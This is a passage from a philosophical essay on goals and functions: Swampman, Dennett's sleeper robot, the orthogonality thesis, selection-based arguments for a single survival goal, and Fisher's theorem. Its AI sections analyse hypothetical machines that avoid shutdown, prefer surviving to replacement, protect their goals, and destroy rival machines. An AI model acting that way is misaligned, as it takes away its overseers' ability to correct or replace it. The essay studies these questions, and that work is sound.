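Another reply is that the theory isn't about how people ordinarily talk. Garson suggests treating it either as an analysis of how modern biologists use the word "function" or as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H₂O. A clear, drinkable liquid made of something else would not be water, even if it were natural to call it that. Similarly, it doesn't count against the theory that most people would unhesitatingly say Swampman's heart is for pumping.

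Those who take Swampman as a refutation can answer that the lion's stubs are a convenient example because they do nothing, whereas Swampman's heart keeps him alive. If it began to quiver an hour after the lightning, he would collapse, and a doctor who treated it as a failing pump might save him. Yet on the selected-effects theory, no part of him would have malfunctioned. His friends could also predict his movements by supposing that he was thirsty, as reliably as they had predicted Davidson's, because the brain state that is thirst in Davidson has the same effects in Swampman.

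The disagreement is partly about what talk of functions is meant to explain. In *Teleology*, Tugby uses Garson's distinction between asking why a part is there and asking what it does. Davidson's heart is there partly because of millions of years of selection, and Swampman's is there because of a freak accident, but both hearts do the same thing for the body. Tugby considers selected functions an important class, but concludes that a theory that explains functions by selection cannot cover all of them if unselected ones are even possible.

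Swampman is therefore a small problem for the selected-effects theory as an account of why parts exist, but a much bigger one for the claim that wanting depends on selection. The comparison with water is weaker here, because "wanting" is not a technical term of evolutionary biology, and Swampman's behaviour is the same kind of evidence we use to judge what other people want. To deny that he wants water, a defender of the claim has to say that a state can guide him to a tap, make him try another if the first fails, and make him stop once he has drunk, just as a desire would, without being a desire.

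Garson's version only partly avoids this result. If Swampman tries several taps and returns to the only one that works, his habit of going there acquires a function. His thirst does not, unless some process also retained it over an alternative. It is also unclear when the habit acquires its function. Jerry Fodor raised this problem against Fred Dretske, who held that learning can give an inner state a definite meaning. Fodor asked whether anything marks the end of the learning period, after which the state can be mistaken.

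### Ends that come from present organisation

On organisational accounts, a living thing's purposes come from the way it keeps itself going. The heart pumps blood, the blood supplies the other organs, and the other organs keep the heart alive. Dong and Piccinini describe the version by Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno, who call this mutual dependence "closure". A part has a function if it helps to maintain the system and the system in turn maintains it. The idea is closely related to autopoiesis.

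On the organisational view, a bacterium has goals because it will fall apart if it stops producing itself. But a candle flame also has to keep burning to exist, so if self-maintenance were enough, flames would have goals too. Organisational theorists therefore generally require distinct parts that depend on one another, and Mossio and Leonardo Bich add that the system must regulate itself. Swampman meets these conditions as soon as his body is working. However, needing something may not be the same as aiming at it, and van Hateren's doubt about treating survival as a goal applies here too.

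Organisational accounts have difficulty explaining reproductive functions. Sperm clearly have a function, but they do nothing to maintain the man who produces them. Capraru adds the example of *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that changes the behaviour of infected mice in a way that helps it to spread. Spreading the parasite seems to be the function of this change, even though it does not help the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together, to survive. Organisational theorists could count a whole lineage as the system that maintains itself, but a trait's function would then depend on what it did for earlier generations, which is close to the selected-effects theory.

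Dong and Piccinini avoid the problem by defining functions as regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, which they list as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. Requiring regularity excludes flukes. A headache that sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office does not give headaches the function of saving people from bombs. On this account, the new sugar-digesting mutation has its function at once. However, the account takes the goals as its starting point. Dong and Piccinini say that populations must pursue these goals to continue existing, but antelope populations must also avoid being hit by large asteroids to continue existing, and that does not make avoiding asteroids a goal of any antelope.

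Malfunction is harder to explain without appealing to history. If a part's function is what it contributes to the system, a heart that contributes nothing seems to have no function, and so cannot fail to perform it. Brandon Conley's solution, which Dong and Piccinini adopt, is to compare the heart with similar parts in similar organisms. This works when there are plenty of healthy hearts to compare it with. It would work for Swampman if he counted as similar to ordinary people, but not for a creature that formed by chance and resembled no other.

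On feedback accounts, whether a thing has a goal depends only on how it responds to disturbance, not on whether it produces itself. These accounts go back to the study of control systems in the 1940s. Capraru gives the example of a homing missile, which, within limits, will reach its target from many starting points and correct itself if something knocks it off course. The correction has to come partly from the thing itself. A marble in a bowl fails this test because, although it ends up in the same place from many starting points, it does so only because of gravity and the shape of the bowl. A pigeon flying home in a strong wind passes, and so does a thermostat.

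An account based only on present organisation has difficulty explaining how a feedback system can malfunction. Suppose a thermostat has a faulty sensor and holds the room at 25 °C with its dial at 20. It corrects every departure from 25 °C, so if we go by its behaviour, 25 °C is its goal and it is working perfectly. To say that it is failing, we need to know what its makers intended the dial to do. A missile can also chase a target that has already blown up, leaving it no actual target to reach. Capraru calls the end states of such systems "homestates" rather than goals. He combines this idea with a historical theory, on which a part's function is to contribute to a homestate in the way that its predecessors did.

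Tugby instead bases many cases of goal-directedness on powers, which are capacities that things have now. Salt is soluble even if it stays in its jar. A knife can likewise have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so no future event needs to influence the present. The missile's missing target also becomes less puzzling, because the missile can have the power to pursue targets even when there are none. Swampman shares every power of Davidson's that depends only on the arrangement of his molecules, so lacking a past would not prevent him from having goals.

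Tugby thinks that thermostats are arguably goal-directed and that the water and rock cycles might be too, whereas Heylighen denied that rivers have goals. Some Aristotelians believe that all powers point towards what they would bring about, which would mean that salt points towards dissolving. That may be right about the nature of salt, but a useful theory of goals has to add something that distinguishes a thirsty animal from a salt crystal.

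### The sleeper's robot

Many people would say a thermostat has a goal only in a second-hand sense, because it keeps a room at 20 °C for someone who wanted the room warm. Philosophers draw a similar distinction about meaning. The words on a shopping list have "derived" meaning, which depends on the people who write and read it, while a person's thoughts supposedly have "original" meaning, which does not depend on anyone else. *Machine Intentions* considers the corresponding distinction for agency, where the question is whether a machine acts on its own purposes.

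Daniel Dennett rejects the idea that people have original meanings or goals while machines have only derived ones. He begins with a drinks machine designed for American quarters. For some years Panama issued a coin of the same size, weight and metal. Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama, and the local bottler chooses it because it accepts these coins. The state that used to register an American quarter now registers a Panamanian one, and an American quarter now counts as a fake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Few people would object, because few believe that the machine's states have any meaning of their own.

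Suppose someone wants to experience the 25th century and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years, longer than anyone alive today could provide them. A fixed building could not move if someone decided to put a road through it, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a giant robot. The robot has to find energy, detect danger and make its own plans. Other sleepers may have robots too, so it must also be able to compete, bargain and form alliances with them.

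The robot would set itself many subsidiary goals and might spend a century on one of them. Some of its projects could be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting the sleeper. Yet anyone who holds that artefacts can have only derived goals must say that all the robot's plans are derived, since it exists only because its maker wanted to stay alive.

Dennett then points out that Richard Dawkins had described organisms in almost the same way, as "survival machines" for genes. Genes cannot see, move or plan, but those that helped to build bodies that could left more copies. We are to our genes what the robot is to the sleeper. So if the robot's origin makes all its goals derived, all of ours are derived too.

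Dennett acknowledges the objection that the sleeper really wants to survive whereas genes want nothing, so our literal goals would derive from metaphorical ones. He answers that genes only benefit from the design, and that the real source of our goals is the process of natural selection. Selection represents nothing, but it favours things for some of their effects rather than others. Hearts, for example, spread because they circulated blood, not because of their rhythm. Derived goals can therefore originate in a process that represents no goals.

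Dennett proposed in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" that our goals are only derivatively our own because selection shaped our brains. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers simply dismissed this proposal, although the biology behind it was uncontroversial. Most of them would accept that selection shaped human brains, but the claim about our goals is a separate one.

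If all goals are derived, we can't dismiss a machine's goals just because they are derived. Our own goals could still be real, and Dennett is willing to call them that. People could also still want things that are bad for their genes, just as the robot can act against the sleeper's interests. More surprisingly, there may be no exact fact about what we mean or want. If the only standard is what selection favoured, and two interpretations fit the evidence equally well, Dennett holds that nothing deeper makes one of them correct. We could not settle the matter by introspection, just as nothing inside the drinks machine settles which country's coins it accepts.

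Someone can accept that our purposes come from selection without accepting this indeterminacy. Millikan holds that what selection favoured is a historical fact, even if nobody can discover it. *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* traces her disagreement with Dennett to his order of explanation. He interprets even nature's designs as if they came from an agent with beliefs and desires, and such interpretation always leaves the interpreter some freedom.

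*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), one of several replies from defenders of original goals, argues that Dennett has not shown that thoughts lack content of their own. Street signs get their meaning from people's thoughts because people use the signs to communicate. But genes do not use anyone's thoughts to represent anything, and even if evolution equipped us with some innate knowledge, that knowledge would not represent anything to the genes.

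Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, also objects that having an outside cause is not enough to make something derived. In his example, his shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but its colour is not derived from his carefulness. A programmer's intention is enough to give a computer a function, but he argues that natural selection is not enough to give a human mind one.

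Part of his case relies on a dispute about what selection explains. Elliott Sober has argued that selection only eliminates variants, so it doesn't explain why an individual animal has a useful trait. The animal has the trait because it inherited a mutation that produced it, and would still have it if an uncle who lacked the trait had survived. Neander replied that selection is cumulative. By removing some variants, it changes which ones later mutations can build on, so it helps explain how complicated traits arise. Neander's reply seems right for eyes and brains, which evolved in many steps. Nanay also notes that Dennett needs selection to explain only why minds like ours are common in the population, not why any particular person has one.

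Nanay's other argument is about sorting parts into kinds. Earlier hearts' pumping can make a person's heart for pumping only if all these hearts belong to the same kind. Shape can't define the kind, since fish and crocodile hearts have different numbers of chambers and some hearts are malformed. Defining it by function would be circular. Defining it by descent would include too much, because an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg are inherited versions of the same limb.

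This objection would apply to the whole selected-effects theory as well as to Dennett. A proposal by Neander and Rosenberg, which Garson mentions, may answer it by dividing lineages wherever the selection pressures change. Forelimbs that spread because they were good for walking then belong to a different kind from those that spread because they were good for flying. Nanay would object that this way of sorting parts already relies on function. But the theory defines function in terms of selection, so it can use facts about selection to sort the parts without circularity.

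Finally, Garson denies that natural selection and deliberate design are two forms of a single process. A designer chooses among imagined possibilities, whereas selection works on organisms that already exist. The sleeper had survival in mind before the robot existed, but nothing had our survival in mind before there were people. The difference is real and makes the robot's original assignment clearer than ours, but it does not obviously make the robot's later plans any less its own. The robot would carry on as before if the sleeper had a change of heart while dreaming, whereas a shopping list changes its meaning if the shopper decides that "milk" means oat milk.

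Dennett's parallel therefore makes it hard to dismiss the robot's goals just because someone built the robot. It shows less convincingly that our own goals are borrowed, because a goal can come from somewhere else and still belong to whoever now acts on it.

The table applies the theories to four cases, including some that their defenders do not discuss.

| Theory | Thermostat | Bacterium | Swampman | Dennett's robot |
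|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Only the purpose its makers gave it | Its parts have functions | No functions, and no wants if wanting requires them | Only its maker's purposes, unless learning counts as selection |
| Garson's generalised version | Only the purpose its makers gave it | Its parts have functions | None at first, but he can acquire some by learning | Can acquire functions of its own if it learns by trial and error |
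| Organisational | No ends of its own, since it does not maintain itself | Has ends | Has ends from the start | Depends on how far it repairs and maintains itself |
| Feedback | Has a goal, the temperature it holds | Has a goal, more sugar | Has goals | Has goals |
| Powers (Tugby) | Arguably goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed, with the same present powers as Davidson | Goal-directed |
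| Dennett | Has a derived goal | Has goals derived from natural selection | As easy to interpret as Davidson, with no deeper fact to find | Has derived goals, as we do |

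## Whether everything that survives must share one final goal

Dennett traced our goals to natural selection but allowed that they could be as varied as they look. Some writers go further and argue that selection leaves only things that keep themselves in existence, so every survivor's final goal must be to exist. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. If these writers are right, we could know the final goal of any long-lived creature or machine without examining it.

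### Which goals are possible and which would last

These writers oppose the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that, in principle, an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal could be. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant agent could therefore care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

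One of Bostrom's examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

Evolution seems unlikely to produce many such people. Pain usually goes with injury, and they would move their injuries to Tuesdays instead of avoiding them. This doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, which implies only that such people are logically possible. Bostrom notes that giving a machine a particular goal might still be difficult in practice, and he expects evolved aliens to care about familiar things such as food, temperature, injury and offspring.

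*General purpose intelligence* defends a slightly narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. It leaves out goals that are too complicated to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and does not try to show that goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". It mainly argues that the alternative is hard to believe. If all superintelligent machines ended up with the same few goals, anyone who tried to build one with a different goal would fail, even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. The paper also argues that this view would need to explain why failed attempts all lead to the same goals instead of different ones.

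Natural selection is a possible answer to that last question, because it can eliminate most of a scattered set of variants. An argument from selection might therefore show that geniuses who care only about sand rarely last, but not that they are impossible.

### The argument for a single goal

The argument has three steps:

1. Whatever fails to perpetuate itself disappears.
2. So whatever remains acts to perpetuate itself.
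3. So self-perpetuation is its only final goal, and its other goals are means to that.

Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, applies this to apple trees and machines. He says that the goal of an apple tree's genes is to exist, and that juicy apples get people to look after the tree. Similarly, a machine makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise turn it off. Berglas expects the paperclips to stop once people lose control. He argues that if several superintelligent machines all make paperclips and an error deletes this goal from one of them, that machine no longer wastes resources on paperclips, so it becomes better at existing than the others and eventually displaces them.

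Freestone reaches the same conclusion from a bacterium, *Aliivibrio fischeri*, that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid supplies the bacteria with sugar, and their glow matches the night sky and hides the squid's silhouette from predators below. Each bacterium constantly releases small amounts of a signalling substance, which drifts away in open water but builds up inside the crowded organ. Above a certain concentration, the bacteria start to glow. Freestone says it would be backward to treat their survival as a by-product of glowing. He thinks people who worry about AI make this mistake when they treat a machine's assigned task as its final goal and its survival as a means.

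### From surviving to wanting to survive

Freestone admits that the first step is a tautology, but the second step adds a claim by treating anything that "has not disappeared yet" as something that "acts to keep going". A granite boulder can outlast whole species without acting to survive. Freestone himself lists living things that cause their own decline, such as predators whose numbers crash because they eat too much of their prey, and parasites that kill their hosts too quickly. Almost every species that ever existed survived for a time and then died out.

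It is also unclear what the "self" in self-perpetuation is. The giant Pacific octopus dies soon after it reproduces, so it is hard to argue that its one goal is to exist. Berglas concludes from such cases that genes, not animals, struggle to survive. But then the final goal belongs to the genes, and a human gene failed Bourrat and Barron's test of whether something is even a candidate for having goals.

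A more basic problem with the third step is that differential survival explains which individuals remain in a population, but not what motivates them. A tennis club that expels everyone who stops paying the subscription will end up with only paying members, but paying is not why they belong. An animal can eat because it is hungry and mate because it feels desire, without ever representing its own survival or that of its genes. People who use contraception even act on sexual desires that selection favored because they led to offspring, while preventing conception.

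Freestone could reply that he never meant a represented goal. He thinks that all goals are illusory to some extent, and claims only that self-perpetuation is a goal if anything is. This makes his conclusion easier to defend but much weaker. Bostrom could accept that the bacteria's glow has a function and that their behaviour as a whole has the as-if goal of perpetuating them. He uses "final goal" to mean one that guides an agent's planning, and the bacteria don't show that all planners must have the same one.

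Heylighen starts from nearly the same premise as Berglas, that selection has directed organisms towards survival, growth and reproduction. But he concludes that each organism has many values, which respond to different circumstances and never add up to a single score. A person who wants to lose weight remembers this when slightly hungry but eats without restraint when very hungry. He considers this inconsistency useful, because it lets an animal that is busy with one thing switch to another when a twig cracks behind it. If he is right, selection for a single outcome tends to produce creatures with several goals.

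### How fast selection removes a costly goal

The argument could still be right about populations in the long run. Berglas's prediction requires that copies inherit their makers' goals, that there are enough rounds of copying, and that variants compete for limited room. Without that competition, the paperclip makers would shrink only as a share of the population.

How many rounds are enough depends on the cost of the extra goal. Suppose half of a population makes paperclips, and that this reduces each member's copying success by 1%. The ratio of paperclip makers to the rest starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.99 in each generation. When they are 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, so the number of generations *n* satisfies

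0.99ⁿ = 1 ÷ 99

which gives *n* = ln 99 ÷ −ln 0.99, or about 457. For bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, that is just over six days. With a human generation of 25 years, it is more than 11,000 years. If the cost is 0.1% instead of 1%, it takes about 4,600 generations.

A newly built machine has been through no generations. A reader who commented on Berglas's essay contrasted such a machine with an AI we might meet after it had crossed the universe, because some kind of selection would probably have shaped that AI by then. Berglas also has the improvement begin in a single machine, whereas the calculation starts with it in half the population. A lone mutant with so small an advantage usually dies out.

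Copying errors can add goals as well as delete them. Suppose one copy in 1,000 acquires a useless goal that reduces its copying success by 1%. In the long run, about 10% of the population would have such a goal (0.001 ÷ 0.01), because at that level selection removes these goals as fast as errors add them. The population would therefore never come to consist entirely of agents that pursue only existence.

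A goal beyond survival may also reduce competitiveness by far less than 1%. *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012) describes two hypothetical neighbouring civilisations that begin to colonise an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible. The essay argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at close to the maximum speed and create the happy lives later, in systems behind the frontier. This seems right for a race into empty space, but it is less convincing if the Locusts turn back and attack, because the Eudaimonians would have fewer resources left for defence after spending some on happiness.

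### Whether selection favours intelligence itself

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a more careful argument from selection and reaches a different conclusion. It accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to paperclips is possible, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would be unlikely to end with one. It predicts that selection will favour goals tied to intelligence itself, such as understanding more, keeping options open and becoming more capable.

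The essay's main reason is that a simple-minded goal is a burden. "Paperclip" is an everyday human concept, so a machine that keeps revising its understanding of physics must keep working out what counts as a paperclip. It must also keep pursuing the goal after learning that it was an accident of training, refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that have no such burden. Intelligence, by contrast, is useful almost everywhere, unlike claws, which help only in some ways of life.

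One objection is that a paperclip maker can value intelligence as a means and study physics as hard as anyone. The essay acknowledges this but argues that selection tests whether a whole system of motives holds up under reflection and surprise, which takes more than choosing the right means once. That may be so, but the essay does not estimate how much of a machine's resources would go to keeping track of what a paperclip is. The share could be 1% or a billionth, and the time selection needs depends on its size.

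Selection also probably does not favour intelligence in general. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. If an attached sea squirt valued thinking for its own sake, it would use food on thinking that no longer helped it survive.

A reader of the LessWrong essay raised a related objection, citing the success of ants. Very clever agents might lose to huge numbers of simple ones that copy themselves quickly, with few resources, and steal useful mechanisms from their competitors. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply is reasonable for ants but weaker for agents that copy themselves faster. When people used antibiotics to change the environment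 of disease-causing bacteria, resistant strains evolved.

The essay also draws on the philosopher Nick Land's idea that selection can turn means into ends. For example, an animal might explore because exploring leads to food, and its descendants might come to enjoy exploring for its own sake. This is plausible, but it counts against a single final goal, because a creature could end up with many ends if useful means become ends.

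The essay lists observations that would count against its argument. One would be finding that self-modifying systems naturally protect whatever goals they started with. Another would be finding that agents with narrow, rigid goals regularly beat intelligence-optimising agents in complex environments. The essay reports no experiments on either question.

Selection of any kind also needs competitors, and the first very capable machine might not allow any. Several readers objected to Berglas that a paperclip maker with a head start would destroy its rivals early in their development and protect its own goal from change, since both lead to more paperclips. Berglas agrees that natural selection would not apply to a single AI, but doubts that it would remain a single AI. He argues that it would run on many computers and that its parts would compete. For example, if one part developed a better theorem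 prover, the others would adopt it and the old one would die out.

The theorem prover is a poor example, because the machine would presumably choose whichever prover was more useful for making paperclips. That is artificial selection, with the machine setting the criterion much as a wheat grower does, and it would preserve the original goal. Berglas's argument is stronger if some parts of the machine could copy themselves in ways that harmed the whole, as cancer cells do in a body. Natural selection would then operate inside the machine, and the outcome would depend on how well the machine could stop such copying.

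The LessWrong essay calls this possibility of an early, permanent victory the crux. It argues that even a machine with no rivals would have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not foresee, all of which takes continual thought. But the machine would do that thinking to protect its paperclips, so the need for it gives the machine no reason to stop wanting them.

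### Survival as a means to other ends

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Agents with very different final goals might therefore behave alike. His examples of such instrumental goals are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi can calculate more of them the longer it runs, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it places no value on existing.

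Even a modest goal can have this effect. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using more resources to check that there really are 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the agent would have no reason to stop unless it had something better to do. An observer might think its final goal was expansion. Survival-seeking behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, because Bostrom's theory and Freestone's both predict it.

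Freestone puts survival first because a thing can survive without pursuing any other goal but cannot pursue another goal without surviving. This shows that survival is a precondition for other goals, which is different from being a final goal. A traveller to Lisbon has to keep breathing on the way, and she could also breathe at home, but breathing is not the purpose of her trip.

We can tell the two apart only in a case where survival and the other goal conflict, just as Adler needed chemicals that separated taste from food value. Suppose the pi machine can either go on existing with a different goal or let us erase it and start a faster machine that calculates pi. It should choose to go on existing if survival is its final goal, and accept replacement if calculating pi is. Bostrom argues that for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, preserving its goals may matter more than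 preserving any particular copy. One of Berglas's readers pointed out that people could build a machine whose goal was to do a job and then shut down, so an agent may not even need to outlast its task.

Even if we knew that an agent's only final goal was survival, we would know little about what it would do. *General purpose intelligence* describes an AI with two components. The first has self-preservation as its main goal, and the second threatens to erase it unless it makes progress towards an assigned target. To survive, the first component will work hard at whatever the second can measure, from solving equations to making paperclips. Berglas's paperclip machine is in much the same position as long as its owners can turn it off.

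### Too many possibilities to check

Heylighen rejects both of Bostrom's theses for agents that have to act in the real world. His reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of an action's countless possible consequences are worth considering. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so 60 turns allow 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Most real situations are far more open-ended than chess.

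Heylighen concludes that no agent could form a neutral picture of the world, work out every consequence and score each one against a single goal. Animals manage because their values direct their attention. A foul smell, for instance, is unpleasant and also predicts that eating its source will make the animal ill. He therefore thinks that intelligence depends on values that evolved along with it, and that one cannot simply attach intelligence to an arbitrary goal. He thinks language models avoid the frame problem in a similar way, by absorbing human values along with human knowledge from what people have written.

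He makes a similar argument against instrumental convergence. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, termites, nesting birds and software bugs. The solutions would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but increases the risk of rust.

Heylighen is right that exhaustive search is impossible, but an agent with a single goal can do without it. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, looked only some moves ahead and judged the resulting positions by rules of thumb. Those rules served the goal of winning and gave the computer no other goal. Heylighen answers that such rules depend heavily on the type of problem, and an agent in the open world would certainly need a great many of them. It might have to learn them from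 experience, as animals do. Still, the rules could all serve one goal, and the frame problem does not require them to be humane.

Instrumental convergence doesn't require a complete list of obstacles either. People save money without listing every emergency in which they might need it. Heylighen's argument therefore rules out an agent that perfectly maximises a single quantity, but not one that pursues a single goal imperfectly yet well enough to be dangerous.

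### A different conclusion from the same physics

Freestone supports his argument by noting that anything that lasts must resist increasing entropy. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also starts from entropy but denies that agency is fundamentally a drive for self-preservation at any cost.

Kiefer describes life as entropy maximisation under constraints. Energy tends to spread out however it can, and structures such as genes and bodies channel it, much as a well-built stack of logs directs air through a fire. These constraints explain why an animal protects its own form. The underlying tendency is common to all living things and isn't tied to any one form, which is why Kiefer calls selfishness a "learned behavior" of life. He says that preserving a local structure above all else is characteristic of cancer. However, he denies that selfishness is fundamental only when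 the self is defined narrowly.

One of the models he cites, called empowerment, shows how an agent might protect itself without valuing survival. It scores an agent's situation by

*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*)

where *S* is the state that results, *A* is the action the agent takes, and *H* is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when many different states are possible, and the second is low when the agent's action determines which of them occurs. Suppose an animal has four moves that it makes equally often, each leading reliably to a different place. Its score is 2 − 0, or 2 bits. If it ended up in one of the four places at random whatever it did, the score would be 2 − 2, or zero. A dead animal also scores zero, because only one state is left. An agent that maximised this score would tend to avoid death simply because death removes its options.

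Models of this kind have produced exploratory and apparently goal-directed behaviour in simulations, but that doesn't show that real animals maximise such a score. The general appeal to entropy is even weaker. A dead fish produces entropy as it decays, so entropy production can't distinguish a living fish that has goals from a dead one that has none.

Kiefer uses "deep" alignment to mean having the kind of motivation that makes it possible to value anything at all. He believes that random fluctuations help drive the actions of living agents, and he thinks programs on ordinary digital computers lack deep alignment because these machines suppress such fluctuations in their hardware. He admits that, on his account, plankton would be deeply aligned with humans. An agent would also need to act on a scale comparable to ours to agree with us about any particular goal, and it would need a similar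 culture and learning history to agree with us about matters such as taste or politics.

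## Whether natural selection has a single target, and whether humans still pursue it

The arguments for a single final goal assumed that selection favours one outcome, which was existing in some arguments and thinking well in others. Biologists use "fitness" to mean whatever selection favours, and many describe natural selection as a process that maximises it. If they are right, we can compare what people want with a definite standard. But fitness has several definitions, and under some of them selection can reduce average fitness.

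### Fisher's theorem and the trees

The best-known mathematical support for this description is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. It sets the rate at which average fitness increases equal to the genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much the members of a population differ in fitness because of their genes. For populations with separate generations, the usual version is

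increase in average fitness = genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

In the earlier example of the A's and B's, average fitness starts at 3.5. Every individual's fitness is 0.5 away from the average, so the variance, which is the average of the squared differences, is 0.25. The theorem gives an increase of 0.25 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.07, which matches the actual rise to 3.57 in the first generation.

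Average fitness can fall, and Fisher published an example in which it does. His theorem seems to imply that it never falls, since a variance cannot be negative, and he had earlier compared the theorem to the second law of thermodynamics.

In a sexual species, average fitness can fall without any selection. Suppose a gene comes in two versions. Individuals with one of each have a fitness of 1, and individuals with two copies of the same version have a fitness of 0.8. If every individual starts with one of each, the average fitness is 1 and the variance in fitness is zero. After random mating, half of the next generation has two copies of the same version, so the average fitness drops to 0.9.

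In 1972 George Price proposed an interpretation in which the theorem is true but covers only part of the change in fitness. Each version of a gene has an average effect, which is how much an extra copy adds to fitness on average in the present population. The theorem describes how fitness would change if selection altered how common the versions are while these average effects stayed fixed. That change is never negative. (The variance in the formula is likewise only the "additive" part, which comes from adding up the average effects.) In the example just given, neither version became more common, so the part of the change that the theorem covers is zero, and the whole drop comes from the way mating recombined the versions.

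Selection itself can also reduce average fitness. In a hypothetical population of bushes that bear many fruits, some evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die, leaving more water and nutrients for the trees. The trees take over even though trunks require a lot of energy. Once there are only trees, they shade one another, and each bears fewer fruits than the bushes did.

An invented example shows which part of this the theorem captures. A bush among bushes bears 10 fruits, and a lone tree among bushes bears 12. As trees spread, both yields fall linearly, to 6 for a tree among trees and 2 for a lone bush among trees. Fitness is the number of fruits, and the plants reproduce asexually. When half the plants are trees, a tree bears 9 fruits and a bush 6, so the average is 7.5. In the next generation, 60% of the plants are trees. If trees still bore 9 fruits and bushes 6, the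 average would rise by 0.3, which is the increase the theorem gives (the variance in fitness, 2.25, divided by the average, 7.5). But the extra shade reduces the yields to 8.4 and 5.2, so the average falls to 7.12.

Biologists disagree about whether the 0.3 should be called the effect of natural selection. Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, argues that it should. Selection has no foresight, so a measure of its effect this year should leave out next year's shade. He would also leave out the effects of recombining genes. In a plant that fertilises itself, individuals with two different versions of a gene become half as common each generation, which can change the average height of the plants even if they all leave the same number of offspring. Nobody would attribute that change to selection, and Grafen sees no reason to treat fitness differently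 from height.

Birch argues the opposite in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Selection often changes the average effects of genes by changing how common the genes are, so it causes some of the change that the theorem leaves out. In the invented example, selection spread the trees that cast the shade, so it also caused the fall. The philosopher Samir Okasha has suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that this reading is empty when selection cannot act without changing the environment, in the broad sense of "environment" that the reading needs. He prefers a more modest reading from Warren Ewens, in which the theorem identifies the part of the change that one can calculate without knowing who mates with whom.

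Grafen's definition seems a reasonable measure of the strength and direction of selection at a given moment. But a population can respond to selection for higher fitness in every generation and still end up with lower average fitness than it started with. The trees are one example. Patrick Moran described another in 1964, a two-gene model in which average fitness falls even though no individual's fitness depends on what the others are like.

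### Measures of fitness that disagree

In the examples so far, fitness was the number of offspring that an individual leaves in one generation. Suppose that one type of annual plant leaves one offspring and four in alternate years, while another leaves 2.2 every year. The first type has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.2. But growth multiplies from year to year, so over two years the first type increases 4-fold (1 × 4) and the second 4.84-fold (2.2 × 2.2). After ten years, one plant of the first type has 1,024 descendants and one of the second about 2,656. The geometric mean, the steady yearly rate that would give the same total growth, predicts which type wins. It is 2 for the first type and 2.2 for the second.

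Smith and colleagues discuss a more realistic case, an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or lie dormant in the soil. If every year is good, the plant does best when all its seeds germinate at once, because some dormant seeds die before germinating. But then a single drought that killed every seedling would wipe out its line. Keeping some seeds dormant, which biologists call bet-hedging, means fewer offspring in good years but saves the plant's line in a drought.

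The geometric mean predicts that bet-hedging will evolve, but not exactly how much. It leaves out the bad luck that can wipe out a new variant while it is still rare. When Smith and colleagues instead compared variants by their chance of taking over the population, the plants in their model evolved to germinate a smaller proportion of their seeds.

The speed of reproduction can matter too. Suppose members of one type produce 0.2 offspring a day and live for ten days on average, while members of another produce 0.4 a day and live for five. Both leave an average of two offspring, but if there is plenty of room, the slower type multiplies about 2.7-fold in ten days and the faster type about 7.4-fold. The faster type therefore has the advantage after a disaster kills most of the population. When the habitat is full, the number of offspring per lifetime may better predict which type spreads, depending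 on the stage of life at which crowding does harm.

Another problem with the idea that selection maximises average fitness is that average fitness, measured by surviving offspring, cannot rise when a habitat is full. If a population's size is constant, its members leave an average of one surviving offspring each, however well adapted they become, although some can still leave more than others.

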